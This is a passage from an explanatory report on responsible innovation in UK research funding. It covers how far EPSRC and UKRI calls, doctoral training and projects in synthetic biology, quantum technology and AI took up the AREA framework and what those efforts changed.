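A research team will learn little from a stakeholder meeting if everyone invited stands to gain from the project or has already written a letter of support. The team can reserve places for people who have refused the technology or might lose from it, and ask every interviewee who else it should talk to, especially anyone likely to disagree. Critics may decline because they suspect that the team will use their names to make the project look respectable. It helps to promise them that they can publish their own account.

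**The questions are too narrow.** Participants keep raising matters that the facilitator has to rule out of scope. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, Stirling (2014) argues that debates about innovation concentrate on "yes or no?" and "how fast?", when the more important questions are often "which way?", "what alternatives?", "who says?" and "why?". The heart sensor team could ask "What would help you live safely at home?" before it mentions a sensor, and let participants add items to the agenda. It will hear about things it cannot fix, such as bus routes and damp flats. It should record these and pass them on to someone who can act on them.

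Engagement can fail because nobody present can act on the answers, and a report addressed to no one in particular is a sign of this. When the organisers of the Japanese gene therapy conference presented the conference to foreign experts, Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, pointed out that no government had asked for it and called it "a parody of democracy". Her criticism was harsh, since the panel had found a real fault in a consent form, but she was right that good conclusions need someone to receive them. A team can avoid this problem by naming the decision maker before recruiting anyone, having that person attend at least part of the session, and agreeing a date for a written reply. If no decision maker will agree, the team should postpone the event.

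**Participants never hear what came of their input.** They give up a weekend, receive a thank-you email and hear nothing more until the team wants a quotation for its final report. This is probably the easiest failure to prevent. Within a month of the board's decision, the engagement lead can send each group its part of the log, including the refusals and the reasons for them. The lead can also set aside enough money for a last meeting after the results are in. Participants who disagree with a refusal can then say so while the team still has staff to answer them.

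## How far have funding calls, proposals and researchers taken it up?

By 2017 about a third of EPSRC's funding calls mentioned responsible innovation, but only around one application in a hundred did. Since 2019 every student joining one of a new generation of Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs) has had to be trained in it, so thousands of young researchers should at least have heard of it. It is much harder to find out whether the training changed any of their research.

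Mentions of responsible innovation, activities and changed decisions each need separate evidence. Anyone with access to a call or proposal can find mentions with a word search. Activities such as workshops and training courses can also be traced, but they are usually reported by the people who ran them. Recognising a changed decision requires knowing what the team would otherwise have done. The heart sensor team could change its design after talking to a nurse without ever having heard of responsible innovation, so a lack of mentions does not prove a lack of changes.

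### Funding calls

Owen and colleagues made the most complete count of mentions. They searched the 299 call documents that EPSRC made public between 2013 and 2017 for "responsible innovation", "responsible research and innovation" and "AREA framework". At least one term appeared in 58 of the documents (19%).

| Year | Share of calls with a mention | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5% | 4 of 74 |
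| 2014 | 9% | 7 of 79 |
| 2015 | 31% | 24 of 78 |
| 2016 | 34% | 19 of 56 |
| 2017 (part of the year) | 33% | 4 of 12 |

The jump in 2015 was mostly due to a change in EPSRC's template rather than its policy. EPSRC added a short paragraph about the framework to the standard text that its staff paste into calls, usually near the end. In 59% of the 58 calls, there was only a pointer of this kind, and applicants had nothing further to do.

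There were about 34 of these pointers, all from 2015 or later. Without them, the share of calls with something more substantial about responsible innovation barely rose, from 7% in 2013 and 2014 (11 of 153) to 9% between 2015 and 2017 (about 13 of 146).

The requirements in the other calls varied. In 19% of the 58, EPSRC told applicants to "consider" or "adhere to" the framework without explaining what that would involve. In one of these, it also listed privacy, trust and public attitudes among the things to consider and warned that it would not fund a project that had overlooked ethical concerns, but it did not say how it would identify such projects. In another 18%, including the 2013 call for CDTs and the call for large quantum technology hubs, EPSRC asked applicants to build activities into their proposals.

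Only two calls explicitly linked responsible innovation to how EPSRC would judge proposals. An EPSRC staff member told Owen and colleagues that research quality always came first, and that even for the bigger grants responsible innovation might be a minor part of one criterion. The council was unlikely to ask a social scientist to review such a small element. Another staff member said that EPSRC had written responsible innovation into calls on sensitive topics, while "for the rest of the community it has been left as guidance".

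### Proposals

Owen and colleagues also searched EPSRC's internal databases for the same terms in every proposal it had received between April 2009 and February 2017. The terms rarely appeared before the policy came out. They appeared in 0.8% of applications in 2013–14, 0.2% in 2014–15 and 1.2% in 2015–16. The number then fell sharply in 2016–17, although the search covered nearly all of that year and about a third of calls still mentioned the terms. Including a paragraph on responsible innovation at the end of a call evidently did little to change what applicants wrote.

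Responsive-mode proposals give the best idea of what researchers wrote when no themed call prompted them. In almost eight years, EPSRC received eight that mentioned responsible innovation, and it funded two. Hardly any researchers raised the subject unprompted, and eight proposals are too few to tell whether mentioning it helped or harmed an application.

Researchers mentioned responsible innovation mainly where EPSRC pressed them to. By value, 81% of the funded projects that mentioned it were in quantum technology (47%), CDTs (25%) or synthetic biology (9%). In the calls for these projects, EPSRC had written a substantial paragraph about responsible innovation and had either required it or told applicants to follow the framework.

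The percentages by value also make uptake look greater than it was, because they count the whole of each grant. A quantum hub's entire grant is counted even if almost all of it goes on equipment such as lasers and refrigerators and only a little on a social scientist. Owen and colleagues say the part of these grants devoted to responsible innovation was probably far smaller.

These counts measure only mentions. Owen and colleagues could not tell from the data what the funded projects went on to do, so some mentions may not have led to any activity. The counts can also miss relevant work, since a team may consult users or think hard about misuse without using any of the search terms. Owen and colleagues accept this, but cite a review which found that such practices tend to match only one of the framework's four dimensions. One of their interviewees had a similar impression of the researchers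 they knew, who were confident about public engagement, but "as regards anticipation, reflexivity and responsiveness we couldn't find any".

Two of the study's four authors, Owen and Macnaghten, helped to write the framework. They would presumably have liked to report that it was widely used, which makes the low numbers more believable. But they also use the results to argue for firmer requirements, and low numbers support that argument. Their judgement matters most in the interviews and in sorting the calls into groups. The totals depend less on it, because another researcher with the same documents and search terms should get roughly the same numbers.

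The bigger problem with the counts is that they end before UKRI existed. UKRI's standard form now includes a question on ethics and responsible innovation, and the University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research*, a guidance page for its staff, warns that UKRI applications will be scored on this. Repeating the keyword search today would probably find the term in almost every grant application, because the question uses it. A count of mentions is therefore no longer a rough measure of researchers' interest, as it was when they were free to leave the subject out.

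### From encouragement to a condition

EPSRC's doctoral centres are a better place to look for responsible innovation activities. In its 2013 call for these centres, issued the same year as the policy, EPSRC encouraged applicants to include responsible innovation in their students' training. It suggested working with social scientists, ethicists and public engagement specialists, but left the content to applicants and did not include the subject in its assessment criteria.

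In December 2016 EPSRC reviewed the 115 centres it had funded. It asked each of them, among other things, what it had been doing to help students "explore, discuss and reflect on the wider ethical issues around their work", and gave responsible innovation training as an example. The centres had 100 words in which to answer. Owen and colleagues analysed the replies, which EPSRC had made anonymous:

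- 91% of centres described some activity related to ethics.
- 60% reported specific training in ethics.
- 13% mentioned responsible innovation, but only vaguely or as something they hoped to do.
- 3.5%, or about four centres, reported specific training in line with the AREA framework.

The 100-word limit might have led some centres to leave courses out of their answers. But EPSRC had named responsible innovation training in the question and was reviewing the centres at the time, so a centre that provided it had good reason to say so. One centre admitted that it had no formal training yet and planned to join a reading group. The 3.5% is therefore probably about right for training under that name. Some of the other centres still addressed the effects of research on society, describing teaching on its environmental, legal or political aspects that did not use the framework.

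EPSRC changed its approach for the next round. Its slide presentation from March 2018, *CDT 2018 Outline Call*, listed training in responsible innovation as one of the key conditions for every centre, together with a minimum of 50 students. In the full call, EPSRC (2018) said that "all students must receive training related to the Responsible Innovation Framework". Students were to learn about the general topic and about issues in their own field, in proportion to the subject of the centre and of each student's project. Centres had to show that they had committed resources to this training, and EPSRC wanted enhanced training in some priority areas.

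Owen and colleagues had discussed their findings with EPSRC in late 2017 and early 2018, so the study may have contributed to the change, though the dates alone can't establish that. In another sign of renewed interest, EPSRC's 2019 delivery plan returned to responsible innovation throughout and contained specific actions, whereas its plan for 2016–19 had mentioned the subject once, briefly. EPSRC also set up an internal working group to raise awareness among its staff. That work was evidently unfinished in December 2022, nine years after the policy, when UKRI's *Market Engagement Questionnaire* (2022) went out to firms that might train EPSRC's staff in "understanding and awareness" of responsible innovation. The delivery plan is evidence only that EPSRC discussed the subject, and the questionnaire only that someone intended to provide training.

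Even in the 2018 call, responsible innovation had a lower status than equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI). EPSRC required every applicant to submit a separate two-page EDI plan with indicators of progress, and said it would follow up the results in its annual monitoring. It did not ask for a separate plan on responsible innovation.

EPSRC funded 75 centres through this call in early 2019, and UKRI funded more centres in AI through a parallel call. According to EPSRC's *2018 CDT Exercise* (2021), the centres were to admit a new group of students each year from 2019/20 to 2023/24. Each centre has at least 50 students, so the requirement covers at least 3,750 people at EPSRC's 75 centres alone. The last group is now in the final year of a four-year doctorate.

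### What the centres provided

Some universities met the requirement with a single event for several centres. On 4 December 2019, the University of Cambridge (2019) brought together the first-year students of all six of its new centres for a compulsory introductory workshop, which ran from 9.30 to 15.30. Staff from the research integrity office and the researcher development team introduced the framework in the morning, and the students worked on case studies in the afternoon. The workshop shows how easily responsible innovation becomes the job of staff who already look after research integrity.

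Other centres bought their training from ORBIT. Its one-day foundation workshop had reached about 2,000 doctoral students and supervisors at 28 centres by 2023. ORBIT's staff describe the workshop in Stahl and colleagues' *Assessing responsible innovation training* (2023), a collection of examples from people who teach the subject. Participants learn about the framework and its critics, work in groups on a case, and present a solution to the trainers. Students can then use an online tool to evaluate their own project and write an action plan.

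ORBIT asks participants before and after its workshops how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am likely to apply RRI practises to my own research". Participants felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards, but ORBIT's staff point out that nobody has checked these ratings against a more objective measure. There were also 270 responses before the workshops and only 149 after them, and participants who were bored may well have left without filling in the second form. Even when participants say they intend to apply responsible innovation, this doesn't show that they later changed their research.

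Ten Holter, Stahl and Jirotka (2022), in *Built in, not bolted on*, studied what directors across the centres were doing in the centres' first year. They concluded that institutionalisation, the process by which a new practice becomes a normal part of an organisation's work, was "highly variegated". Ten Holter's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards a Methodology for Prospective Governance in Quantum Computing Technologies* (2023), gives details of interviews with 28 directors.

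Many directors had first come across responsible innovation while writing their bid. They knew it was compulsory but were unsure what it was. One said, "I think I get RRI and ethics a little bit confused", and others were unsure how it differed from sustainability or diversity. Many centres covered it in their ethics training, and few presented it as a way of doing research. Directors in healthcare were more comfortable with it because their industrial partners already worked under strict rules.

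The provision they described ranged from very thorough to almost nothing:

- Some directors used an outside provider or their university's central training service, while others sent their own supervisors on courses as well.
- At some centres students had to explain their approach to responsible innovation to a supervisor, who then signed it off, or answer questions about it in the viva, the oral examination at the end of a PhD. At others they did not have to reflect on their training at all.
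- At one centre, supervisors who wanted funding for a PhD student had to write about responsible innovation in their proposal, and some of them failed.

The last of these is the most unusual, because it applies to the people who design the projects. In many centres, nobody had systematically checked what supervisors knew about the subject. This makes any assessment of students questionable, since a supervisor who has never heard of the framework will struggle to judge whether a student has used it well.

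The directors acknowledged that pressure from funders was a reason for the training. Without that pressure, one said, "people would generally not care too much about it". They also expected EPSRC to ask about the training at the centres' mid-term review, although EPSRC had not said it would.

Ten Holter invited the directors of 91 centres. 35 replied, but lockdowns during the coronavirus pandemic prevented seven of the interviews. Ten Holter considers the 28 who took part a fair representation of the research fields, and they did cover the whole of EPSRC's remit. But a director who thought the requirement was a nuisance had little reason to spend an hour talking about it, so the centres that did not reply probably did less on responsible innovation on average. The interviews also took place early, when much of the training was still a plan. They had some effect on the directors too, since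 several had never thought of raising responsible innovation with their industrial partners until Ten Holter asked whether they had.

### What students make of it

Directors whose students had already done some training mostly said the students had responded well. Students liked having time to discuss the effects of their work on society and the environment, and one director thought they saw the point "very quickly". A small minority were impatient with questions they considered irrelevant or a constraint on interesting research. This evidence is second-hand and comes from the people responsible for the training, and students may hold back criticism of a compulsory course when speaking to its director.

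*Reflexive, relevant and interactive* (Brahic, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is a small, student-led study of 49 postgraduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at six UK institutions. Most had received no formal training in responsible innovation, and the researchers included a few who had for comparison. The students were generally unaware of formal frameworks such as AREA, but they could give examples of responsible research, often from their own countries and cultures. Master's and PhD students differed in how relevant they thought the subject was. The students wanted interactive training instead of lectures, and some said becoming reflexive was hard.

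The participants had not been taught about the framework, so their not knowing its name does not show that the compulsory training failed. The study measures awareness, which comes before any of the activities or decisions that EPSRC hopes for. It is useful to teachers because it found that students arrive with their own ideas about responsibility, which a course that begins with the four verbs may waste.

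### Has anyone's research changed?

EPSRC wanted the training to affect research. In an annex to the 2018 call, it gave example questions for students. Would the choice of material make a device hard to recycle if it were mass-produced, and could the student adapt the project to avoid this? If a data-mining method might threaten people's privacy in another setting, "can this be designed out?" Could changes to an algorithm reduce its electricity use? EPSRC accepted that a student could not always redesign a project, and suggested that a later project or other researchers might take up the problem instead.

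EPSRC's example questions for students are good ones, and answering any of them honestly could change a thesis. But none involves asking users or members of the public anything, even though the same annex says that stakeholders and the public have an important role.

Few centres seem to have checked whether responsible innovation changed decisions. One of the directors in Ten Holter's study rightly expected students to state where they had considered it and "how that has influenced their project progression". However, this is only the director's description of the requirement, and the thesis does not report what the students wrote.

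A pilot project based at Cranfield University is the most direct attempt to find out how far responsible innovation has been taken up. Rose, Shortland and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students to investigate how the AREA framework affects their work. In *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, they note that there has been little research on whether training in responsible innovation "actually changes design practices".

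The online survey ran from September to November 2022. According to the notes accompanying the data from *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, 138 people responded: 103 PhD students and 35 researchers or academics. They came from 30 institutions and at least 43 disciplines, including computer science (13 people), chemistry (12) and mathematics (11). More than half of the responses (76) came from five institutions, though no institution supplied more than 20.

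This is a respectable spread for a pilot, but the way the researchers recruited respondents limits what can be concluded from the answers. They advertised the survey on social media, emailed it to people they had interviewed, and asked the leaders and administrators of doctoral programmes to pass it on. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so there is no response rate. People with strong opinions about responsible innovation, for or against, are more likely to respond than people who have never thought about it, and the interviewees had already agreed to discuss it once. Recruiting through doctoral centres also brings in students for whom training is compulsory. PhD students gave three-quarters of the responses, so the survey provides much less evidence about the senior academics who decide what to research.

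A survey like this can still show what kinds of change people describe, and whether a mathematician means the same by "responsible innovation" as a roboticist does, but it cannot provide a percentage that applies to EPSRC's researchers as a whole. People who believe they changed a project because of a course may also have been about to change it anyway. The researchers removed the written answers about training from the published data because many of them named a university or a centre, so other people cannot compare what respondents wrote about their training with what they said about their work.

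Regular written records would avoid some of these problems. Christine Aicardi, who teaches responsible innovation at two of the centres funded in 2019, describes one such scheme in Stahl and colleagues' collection. At the end of their first year, students write up to three pages assessing their own project and explaining how they plan to address any issues. Aicardi discusses the draft with each student, and they revise it every year as the research develops. The final version goes into an appendix to the thesis. Every student has to take part, including those with no interest in the subject, and because the first version dates from early in the project, a reader can compare what the student planned with what they did.

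When Aicardi wrote, the first students were just reaching their final year. The reports were uneven but better than expected, and several students had found the exercise more interesting than they thought they would. The exercise takes a lot of time, but each centre pays for only a tenth of a full-time post. It also works best when the teacher knows the research field well, and someone who gives the same introductory workshop to chemists and roboticists cannot know each field that well.

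Funders have since moved towards formal assessment. In its 2018 call, EPSRC already wanted centres to provide "a formal, assessable programme of taught coursework" in technical knowledge and broader skills. When the funding councils announced the next round in 2022, they added responsible innovation to the subjects this coursework should cover. Aicardi noticed that colleagues preparing bids began to take the subject and its teachers much more seriously, and acknowledges that those who teach it benefit from the new rule.

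Marking the work may not make it a better guide to what happened in the research, because students who know that an examiner wants to see a changed design will be tempted to report one. Peter Craigon and Virginia Portillo, who teach responsible innovation at the Horizon centre in Nottingham, raise a different objection in the same collection. They ask why academics should decide whether a student has achieved the aim, if the aim is research that society wants. Their students write a statement on responsible innovation as part of their research proposal, and revise it through three drafts with advice from several people before the project begins. At that stage a student can still change almost anything if the supervisor agrees. At Aicardi's two centres, supervisors do not have to write their own report.

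## What has it changed in synthetic biology and quantum technology?

EPSRC made some of its firmest demands for responsible innovation in synthetic biology and quantum technology, which together accounted for more than half the value of funded projects that mentioned it. Applicants for the largest grants in these fields had to include it. If a funder's requirement can change research, the effect should be visible here. In synthetic biology, funders did change how they award grants, and one scientist described taking their research in a new direction. Quantum researchers and their funders have held two public dialogues, but it is harder to connect these to a decision about research.

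Synthetic biologists design and build biological parts and systems, or redesign natural ones for new tasks. They have used yeast to make an anti-malaria drug, for example, and hope that other microbes will produce fuels or clean up pollution.

Quantum technologies use the peculiar behaviour of matter and light at very small scales to compute, measure or communicate. A large enough quantum computer could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot, and could break widely used forms of encryption.

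### Five questions for scientists

In 2009 and 2010 EPSRC and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) held a public dialogue on synthetic biology. According to BBSRC's *Summary* (2011), 160 members of the public took part, 40 in each of London, Edinburgh, Newcastle and North Wales. Each group met for three workshops. Researchers also interviewed 41 stakeholders, including scientists, companies and consumer groups.

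The participants supported synthetic biology on conditions that varied with its use. They were fairly positive about medical uses such as vaccines. They wanted biofuels to come from agricultural waste, without putting more pressure on farmland. They worried that microbes released to clean up pollution would cause new problems or give people an excuse to ignore the source of the pollution. In farming, they feared that large companies would patent the results and leave developing countries dependent on the West. They did not trust scientists to regulate themselves.

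Workshop participants were also interested in the scientists' motives. They wanted scientists to explain what their research was for, why they had chosen to do it, how they would benefit from it, what other effects it might have, and what made them so sure they were right.

Scientists tended to call synthetic biology transformative but their own work unremarkable, which made it easy to take credit for the field's promise without feeling responsible for its consequences. Some worried about how much influence the public should have on funding priorities. Funders thought engagement would be simpler once the field was more established and its applications more tangible. They were probably right, but Collingridge's argument implies that it would also be harder to change anything by then.

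In BBSRC's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2013), the two councils list what the exercise changed. Participants had worried that funders rewarded technical excellence and could sideline ethical issues. BBSRC responded by giving applicants clearer guidance and making them all consider ethical and social issues when they applied for a grant, instead of later in the process. A joint funding call worth up to £2.4 million asked applicants to explain specifically how they would address social and ethical concerns. BBSRC also added the five questions to a training course for its researchers.

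The funders attribute these decisions to the dialogue, though BBSRC says it also drew on earlier dialogues. BBSRC also looked into having members of the public help shape the new application process, but found this impractical at the time. The councils' list includes no experiment that a laboratory changed or dropped.

### Writing the roadmap

The government next wanted a plan for turning synthetic biology into an industry. The Technology Strategy Board (later Innovate UK) started a group, chaired by Lionel Clarke of Shell, to write one. The group first met in November 2011, and in February 2012 it invited Jane Calvert, who studies the relationship between science and society, because it had no expertise in ethical, social and legal questions. Calvert brought in a colleague, Claire Marris. *Science and Technology Studies in Policy* (Marris and Calvert, 2020) describes what happened next.

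The group had already met four times and settled its main assumptions. It asked Marris and Calvert to lead on a chapter with the working title "acceptability". They proposed calling it "responsible research and innovation" instead, hoping to shift attention from whether the public would accept synthetic biology to why anyone was developing it. The group agreed enthusiastically. It also agreed to change the aim for synthetic biology from "widely publicly supported" to "of clear public benefit", so that developers would have to demonstrate the benefits.

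*A synthetic biology roadmap for the UK*, published by the UK Synthetic Biology Roadmap Coordination Group in July 2012, looked like a success for responsible innovation. It makes responsible innovation one of its five themes, and the chapter includes the five questions from the public dialogue. The chapter also contains Marris and Calvert's definition of engagement as "genuinely giving power to a wide range of diverse social groups", which is stronger than any of EPSRC's four verbs. In 2013, EPSRC cited Marris and Calvert's main page in the acknowledgements to its own framework.

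But late edits changed the meaning of the chapter. The group added "continuing" to the title in case readers thought earlier research had been irresponsible. Other members wrote boxes about the good work funders were already doing, and "public acceptability" returned as a subheading. The chapter's summary suggested that researchers could avoid unintended consequences through "awareness, training and adherence to prevailing regulatory frameworks". Most of the group had no chance to review the final draft. Marris and Calvert don't think anybody set out to undermine them, and take the edits as a sign of how deeply their colleagues held the old assumptions.

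The group never discussed whether jobs and growth should be the main aim of synthetic biology, because it had written them into its definition of the field. It cited a forecast that the world market would reach $10.8 billion by 2016. The report behind this forecast cost about £3,500, so the group did not circulate it, and Marris and Calvert could not check its methods. The group included no critics of synthetic biology, although more than a hundred civil society organisations called for a moratorium on it that same year.

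In July 2013 the science minister, David Willetts, held up the roadmap at a London conference as he announced new money for the field, in a speech that did not contain the word "responsible". The new money brought the total to £126 million.

Marris and Calvert are judging the roadmap by their own ambitious aims, and other participants were more positive. The business department's representative said publicly that involving social scientists had made "a real difference" to the government's thinking. The roadmap also gave research councils a reason to include responsible innovation in their later synthetic biology funding calls. But by the time Marris and Calvert joined, the group had already decided what the money was for, and the two could influence only its conditions.

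### A philosopher in the laboratory

The programme that followed, which BBSRC (2024) values at £114 million, included six Synthetic Biology Research Centres. The funders required the centres to include responsible innovation but did not prescribe how. In *Embedding Responsible Innovation within Synthetic Biology research and innovation*, Pansera, Owen and colleagues (2020) studied BrisSynBio, the centre at the University of Bristol. They interviewed 12 people in 2017, read internal documents, and drew on the experience of the people running the centre's responsible innovation programme. Two of that programme's staff co-authored the study, and most of the interviewees were enthusiasts, both of which would tend to make the results look better than they were.

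BrisSynBio appointed a resident philosopher, who worked alongside the scientists and became a deputy director. Researchers in responsible innovation joined four laboratory groups, which worked on cultured red blood cells, wheat genomics, protocells (simple artificial structures that imitate cells) and biological computing. The centre also trained PhD students and early-career researchers, funded public engagement, and aimed to invite at least four speakers a year on responsible innovation.

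Its most unusual activity was a play, *Invincible*, which the scientists worked on for 18 months with a theatre company called Kilter. The play is set ten years in the future and shows how their research might affect ordinary people. The actors performed it in a flat for small audiences, and the scientists watched and then joined the discussion. In the story, a treatment for depression releases drugs inside the body to control a person's mood. One researcher said the project had made people think beyond their daily laboratory tasks: "Actually controlling someone's mood, that's really dangerous". The centre had planned the play as public engagement, and its manager was surprised by how much it affected the scientists.

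The audiences were less varied than the centre wanted. Interviewees doubted that events like this had reached much beyond the white, middle-class people who usually attend, and said they were still struggling to involve poorer and ethnic minority communities in the city.

Staff had to take part in some activities, but the manager said the centre did not force any project to use responsible innovation. A self-selected group of scientists became the most active, and Pansera and colleagues found that the effects outside this group were "rather minimal". The people working on responsible innovation kept some distance from those working on commercialisation, which is a serious gap in a programme that the government had funded to create an industry.

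One scientist did describe changing their research because they had noticed that people were "a lot more comfortable with things that can't be released" and cannot spread by themselves in the environment. The scientist began to look more at systems that start from living cells and remove their ability to reproduce, while leaving their chemistry available for researchers to use.

This is the closest link in the study between a public concern and a choice in the laboratory, and participants in the 2010 dialogue had raised the same concern about release. The evidence is still weak, because the scientist was describing a developing interest that may not have led to a finished project, and researchers also use cell-free systems for purely technical reasons. The scientist had learned what people thought from "general discussions down the bars and other places", so the formal programme may only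 partly explain the interest.

The centre's manager wanted clear examples of scientists who had changed how they worked, and told Pansera and colleagues, "I'm struggling to understand why we struggle to find those examples!" The director had comments from scientists who said they had thought deeply about the direction of their research. The comments suggest that the programme affected some scientists' thinking, but not that they then chose different experiments.

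Pansera and colleagues recommend studying other centres, since Bristol may not be typical. It already had a strong tradition of public engagement and several leaders who believed in responsible innovation. SBRC Nottingham's *Responsible Research and Innovation* describes social scientists working closely with the centre's scientists and PhD students, and SYNBIOCHEM's *Responsible Research and Innovation* describes an embedded team at the Manchester centre. Taylor, Woods and colleagues' *Intrinsic responsible innovation in a synthetic biology research project* (2023) describes another UK project from the perspectives of its social scientists and microbiologists, and highlights the value of working across disciplines. However, Pansera and colleagues cite earlier work by Taylor and Woods, which found that senior synthetic biologists tended to treat responsible innovation as part of laboratory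 safety, risk assessment and regulation.

### What engineering biology programmes ask for now

UKRI now prefers the term "engineering biology", which covers synthetic biology and the wider work needed to turn it into products. UKRI's *Engineering biology*, an overview last updated in August 2025, lists six "mission hubs", which share £70 million over five years, and 22 smaller awards worth £30.4 million. The overview does not mention responsible innovation, though the terms of individual awards may.

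In 2020 UKRI and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory held a series of events with stakeholders from universities, business, government and funding bodies to agree on a national vision for the field. That vision has guided UKRI's recent investments. Participants in the 2010 dialogue had asked for a chance to contribute early. These events offered one, but UKRI does not list the public among those who attended.

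Doctoral training has a clearer requirement. UKRI's *Doctoral Focal award in Engineering Biology*, part of the scheme that replaces Centres for Doctoral Training, states that programmes should include training in responsible innovation, technical standards and research security. Its more detailed list of compulsory elements includes "awareness of broader issues", among them responsible innovation, and gives the National Security and Investment Act as an example.

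This is a lower standard than in 2018, when EPSRC wanted every student to learn about the framework itself. A programme could probably meet the responsible innovation requirement with a few lectures. UKRI is more exacting about careers and business, requiring each student to spend at least three months on a placement and programmes to develop commercial and entrepreneurial skills.

Innovate UK's 2026 engineering biology competition is less demanding still, with no question on responsible innovation at all.

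Some universities promise more than the funders ask. The University of Oxford's page on engineering biology, *Responsible Research and Innovation*, commits the university to working closely with the public "throughout the innovation and product lifespan". The university also expects widespread confidence in the products to attract "more firms, talent and investment". There is nothing wrong with wanting investment, but this expectation comes close to the concern with public acceptability that Marris and Calvert had tried to remove from the roadmap.

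### The quantum hubs

The UK's national quantum programme funded four large quantum technology hubs, and EPSRC asked applicants for them to build responsible innovation activities into their proposals. At Networked Quantum Information Technologies (NQIT), the Oxford-based quantum computing hub, responsible innovation was a core part of the research plan. Marina Jirotka, who had helped adapt EPSRC's framework to computing, led this work. Her team was therefore part of the hub it was trying to get a response from.

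The team's main early product was *Thinking Ahead to a World with Quantum Computers* (Inglesant, Hartswood and Jirotka, 2016), a survey of the state of responsible innovation in quantum computing. According to its abstract, some quantum technologies were already on the market or close to it, and the ultimate aim of responsible innovation is products and services that the public accepts. This aim is narrower than EPSRC's framework, under which the public could reasonably decide that it did not want a product.

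UKRI includes the report among its examples of good practice. It says that the report identified challenges, recommended ways to handle them, and led to a public dialogue on quantum technologies. UKRI does not name a project that changed as a result. The example usefully shows one activity leading to another, but it is not evidence that a research decision changed.

Kantar, a research company, ran the dialogue in York, Oxford, Glasgow and Birmingham in 2017. NQIT's *EPSRC publishes results of public dialogue on Quantum Technologies* calls it "highly exploratory" and the first substantive evidence of public attitudes to the field. According to NQIT's *Quantum Technologies Public Dialogue Report*, Jirotka sat on the oversight board, and researchers from the hub attended a stakeholder workshop beforehand, answered questions as experts and organised an activity for participants. The researchers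 therefore heard at least some of the discussion themselves.

Physics World's *UK public has little understanding of quantum technologies, says survey* reports that EPSRC hoped to go beyond describing public opinion, to influence scientists' future research priorities and perhaps reveal directions that experts had not foreseen. The headline shows how easily the public's limited knowledge of a technology can become the main finding instead. The obvious response is then to explain the technology better, which repeats the deficit model and leaves the research unchanged.

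### A second dialogue

The later Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub repeated the exercise with the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford. The hub's *Public dialogue on quantum computing* describes an online survey of 1,013 people, which helped the organisers plan four half-day online workshops with 45 participants. In the survey, 60% had heard of quantum computers, but only 11% said they knew more than a little about them.

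The hub wanted up-to-date information on public attitudes "to support on-going engagement work". This is a reasonable aim for an engagement team, but more modest than EPSRC's hope of influencing research priorities. The hub's director, Dominic O'Brien, said it was vital to understand public perceptions as the technology moved from laboratories to real applications. By that point, many decisions about which machines to build will already have been made.

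The Oxford researchers had also been worrying about timing. *Reading the road* (2022) noted that people were now describing some advances as imminent that had seemed remote five years earlier, and that a technology's tipping point is hard to identify while it is still developing. Ten Holter and colleagues (2021), in *Creating a Responsible Quantum Future*, reported a need for responsible innovation in universities, industry and policymaking, and argued for a dedicated national resource to support it. They evidently thought the work inside the hubs was not enough, although they were arguing for more of the kind of work they do themselves.

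In September 2023 the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) held a workshop for specialists in quantum computing, policy and responsible technology. NQCC's *Charting the landscape for responsible and ethical quantum computing* reports that participants often mentioned the UK's world-leading position on responsible innovation in this field. As support, NQCC cites the National Quantum Strategy's emphasis on the subject and the World Economic Forum's use of the UK as a case study. Such mentions in policy documents may well encourage good practice, but they are poor evidence of what happens in laboratories.

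EPSRC's 2026 quantum calls still include responsible innovation, but most of their detailed requirements on engagement concern businesses and other likely users.

### Why synthetic biology has more to show

The public dialogue on synthetic biology was better timed than the first one on quantum technology. It finished before the roadmap, the £126 million and the research centres, so the funders could still use the results when they set the terms for grants. However, they had already committed themselves to the field with seven research networks and a centre at Imperial College London. The first quantum dialogue took place when the hubs were already at work. This was too late to affect the choice of the first hubs, though it may have been early enough to influence later uses of the technology.

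People could also respond to more specific uses in synthetic biology than in quantum technology. Participants in 2010 had opinions about vaccines, fuel crops and patents on food, and attached different conditions to each. In the quantum dialogue, the organisers presented uses that ranged from healthcare to national and economic security. People can have views on these, but a physicist would find it hard to change an experiment in response to a view on national security.

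How much researchers can change in response to public concerns also depends on the kind of risk. A biologist who hears that people fear the release of synthetic organisms can work on cells that don't reproduce. But any sufficiently powerful quantum computer could threaten encryption, however a laboratory builds it, and the remedy is mostly the work of cryptographers and the organisations that hold the data. A hub scientist who hears the public's worries about this could therefore have little to change. Scientists who write quantum algorithms have more choice, because they decide which problems to work on, and patients or public services could help them choose.

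The recorded changes also differ between the two fields. In synthetic biology, BBSRC can point to a new application process, and one Bristol scientist can point to a new interest in cells that cannot reproduce. In quantum technology, the clearest result UKRI gives is the 2017 dialogue itself. Some hub scientists may have made unrecorded changes to their plans after talking to the public. Even at BrisSynBio, which had a resident philosopher and social scientists to watch for such changes, Pansera and colleagues found no systematic way of recording what happened to the research afterwards.

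## What has it changed in AI and autonomous systems?

AI researchers have kept better records of what responsible innovation changed than synthetic biologists have. Since 2019, UKRI-funded university teams have given up a chatbot, stopped using forum posts by children under 13, and added a study of privacy and fairness to a project on consumer surveys. These were modest decisions in small projects, and most came from discussions among researchers, with little input from stakeholders. They are unlikely to have affected the AI systems most people use, because companies build those with their own money and UKRI's conditions do not apply.

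### From one project to a £35 million programme

EPSRC began funding this field in 2011 with the project on which Jirotka and colleagues interviewed computer scientists. The researchers learned the profession's views but not those of its users. Their work led to ORBIT, which began as an observatory for the field and later turned to training.

ORBIT's *What is RRI?* offers universities help with "ensuring compliance with EPSRC mandates". This makes EPSRC sound stricter than it is, since it has few mandates on responsible innovation outside doctoral training. ORBIT also has a journal, the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, which published several of the studies discussed below. Supporters of responsible innovation wrote most of these studies, often about their own projects.

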